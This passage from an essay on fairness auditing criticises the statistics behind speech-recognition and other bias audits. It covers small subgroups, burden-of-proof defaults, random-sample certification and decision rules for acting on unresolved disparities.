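The positive finding is more convincing than the negative ones. The paper concludes from significance tests, without giving intervals for the matched gaps, that the researchers can "reasonably rule out" broad effects of gender, age and socioeconomic background. A non-significant average does not justify this, because within the matched groups women sometimes did much worse than men and sometimes much better. The average could therefore be near zero even if gender mattered a great deal for some speakers.

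The sample was also too small to rule out moderate gaps. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point difference in word error rate takes about 35 speakers per group, if individual speakers' rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. (This figure is for a two-sided test. The one-sided test they describe would need about 28.) Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 140 per group. Few groups could be that large once the 593 speakers were divided by five attributes.

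Some of their cleaning steps could also hide real disparities. They removed speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean, although Wang's primer advises auditors to check first who the outliers are. They also removed noisy recordings, which they say are more common among poorer speakers in this dataset. Removing these recordings helps isolate the effect of a person's voice, but an audit of users' experience should keep them, because someone with a cheap microphone in a noisy apartment still has to use the software there.

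Herron and colleagues' search for the worst-served intersectional group has a circular step, because they included a group only if it had enough speakers to detect a gap as large as the one they observed. A group with an extreme score therefore needs few speakers to qualify, and extreme scores are common in small groups. One recognizer's worst-served group consisted of Native Hawaiian speakers, even though it performed much better for Native Hawaiians overall than for Black speakers. The researchers acknowledge that such fine-grained rankings are more prone to error.

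### Who has to prove what

A regulator who receives an unresolved result has to decide whether the software may be used. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe two possible defaults. Until the data show otherwise, an "optimist" assumes that a model is fair and a "pessimist" assumes that it is unfair.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), like Singh and colleagues' test, assumes a system is fair unless the evidence shows otherwise. At the 5% level, it certifies a violation only if the measured disparity exceeds the tolerance by more than roughly 1.64 standard errors.

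The optimist's default can reward ignorance. Himmelreich and colleagues judge a model by whether its accuracy is high enough for every group, rather than by the gap between groups. The optimist gives the model credit for the highest plausible accuracy in its worst group, and the pessimist for the lowest. Suppose the measured accuracy for that group is 70%:

| People tested in the group | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
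|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 53% |
| 500 | 73% | 67% |

The model is the same in both rows, but a developer who tests another 480 people loses 14 points under the optimist's rule and gains 14 under the pessimist's.

Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this incentive in widely used fairness datasets by giving a model increasing amounts of the available data. The optimist's score generally rose, the opposite of what they had feared. However, they retrained the model each time, so the additional data also made it more accurate. An outside auditor who collects more test data doesn't improve the finished product, so the arithmetic in the table still applies. The result is reassuring for developers who train on the data they collect, but the objection to the optimist's rule still applies to audits.

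Another way to accommodate small groups is to relax the standard for them. Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population, since gaps in small groups are hard to estimate. Himmelreich and colleagues object that with a tolerance of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. They calculate that a European audit might have to consider 2,592 groups, formed by combining three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These groups would average 0.04% of the population, so nearly all of them would be unprotected.

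An audit that samples from all users can approve software that fails far too often for a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that is allowed to fail in at most 5% of cases. It fails in 15% of cases for a subgroup that makes up 1% of users, and in 2% for everyone else. An audit of 400 random cases would approve the system 85% of the time. With 1,600 cases, approval is practically certain, because a larger sample measures the overall failure rate more precisely, and that rate is low.

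Protecting that subgroup requires evidence about the subgroup itself. To have an 80% chance of certifying it when it is served acceptably, the auditor needs about 312 of its members, which means a random sample of 31,200 cases if the subgroup has a 1% share. Even a subgroup with a 10% share would contribute only about 40 cases to an audit of 400. If none of the 40 failed, the auditor still couldn't certify the subgroup with 95% confidence, because a true failure rate of 5% would produce no failures 13% of the time.

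Such requirements would be as hard on organizations that serve small populations as on New York's small employers. A rural clinic that never sees 312 patients from a minority group could fail every year even if its software were perfectly fair. The clinic might then merge its small groups into one or stop using the software for them, and neither would help the people the rule is meant to protect.

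An auditor who can deliberately sample members of the subgroup needs only 312 cases instead of 31,200. A vendor with many customers can pool their data, so a regulator could reasonably require the vendor, rather than each clinic, to prove fairness. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the choice between optimist and pessimist should depend on the risks of the particular use.

### Acting on an unresolved gap

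Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose four responses to an audit, so a regulator doesn't have to treat every unresolved result as a pass or a failure. The responses are to fix the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. The rule for choosing among them combines the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a threshold, the width of the interval and the number of positives in the smaller group. Fan and Wang tested it on simulated audits, where they knew the true gap, and calculated an average cost for each rule.

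| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Confidence interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Always fix the model | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Combined rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The combined rule did best, but its low error rates make it look better than it is. It allows a decision to be postponed for more data or monitoring, and a postponement probably counts as neither a false alarm nor a missed bias. This would explain why the average cost fell by only 19% compared with using the gap alone, while false alarms fell by 90%.

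The second and third rows show, more surprisingly, that fixing every model regardless of the evidence cost less than relying on the interval alone. Fan and Wang had assigned a higher cost to missed bias than to unnecessary fixes, and different costs could reverse the order. The burden of proof in their framework therefore depends on a value judgment about which mistake is worse.

They also applied the rule to 38 audits of standard research datasets. Based on the gap alone, 32 of the models needed fixing. The combined rule recommended fixing eight of those, collecting more data on 20 and monitoring four. Sizable gaps therefore often came with weak evidence, but nobody knows the true gaps in these datasets, so the results can't show that waiting was right in those 24 cases. While an organization waits, people remain subject to the model's errors. In simulations where real bias was very rare,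 a version of the rule with fixed thresholds delayed action too long and cost 54% more than the best possible rule for that setting.

Collecting more data may not settle whether a gap is too large. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor keeps requesting the model's outputs until there is enough evidence to decide whether the gap exceeds a threshold. In audits of true positive rates on census income data, this procedure often ended without a verdict because there were few positives and the gaps were close to the threshold. By Singh and colleagues' formula, showing that a 6-point gap exceeds a 5-point margin takes about 100 times as much data as showing that a 15-point gap does. An auditor who recommends collecting more data should therefore specify how much, and what will happen if the result is still unresolved.

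Some papers make unresolved results hard to overlook. *Same Model, Different People* prints a dagger beside every interval that contains the threshold for its verdict. In the experiments with lower-precision arithmetic described earlier, the daggers identified fragile pass-fail verdicts fairly well. They worked less well for verdicts of equivalence, some of which changed even though they had no dagger.

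*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* introduces a score that counts only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain. An interval from 0.04 to 0.26 scores 0.04, while one from −0.06 to 0.36 scores zero, even though its upper end is higher. This avoids penalizing a model for noise, but testing fewer people also tends to lower the score. On a German credit dataset, an ordinary model had an average of 0.3 certified violations among about 31 groups, but each test set contained only 500 people, so the low count is weak evidence that the model was fair. The paper also uses the score to train fairer models, and acknowledges that this training does little to reduce a real disparity in a group too small for the disparity to be certified.

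It therefore recommends publishing the score with the raw gaps, their intervals, the group sizes and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. A group without a certified gap should count as unresolved. If there is reason to suspect harm, the auditor should turn to other evidence: how the decision procedure works, which information it uses, how a protected attribute could influence the outcome and what the organization is known to have done.

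Suppose a lender's software rejects anyone without a permanent street address. An auditor can predict that it will reject homeless applicants even if the test set contains only three of them. The auditor would still not know how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid, but could ask the lender to justify the rule without waiting for another 300 homeless people to apply.
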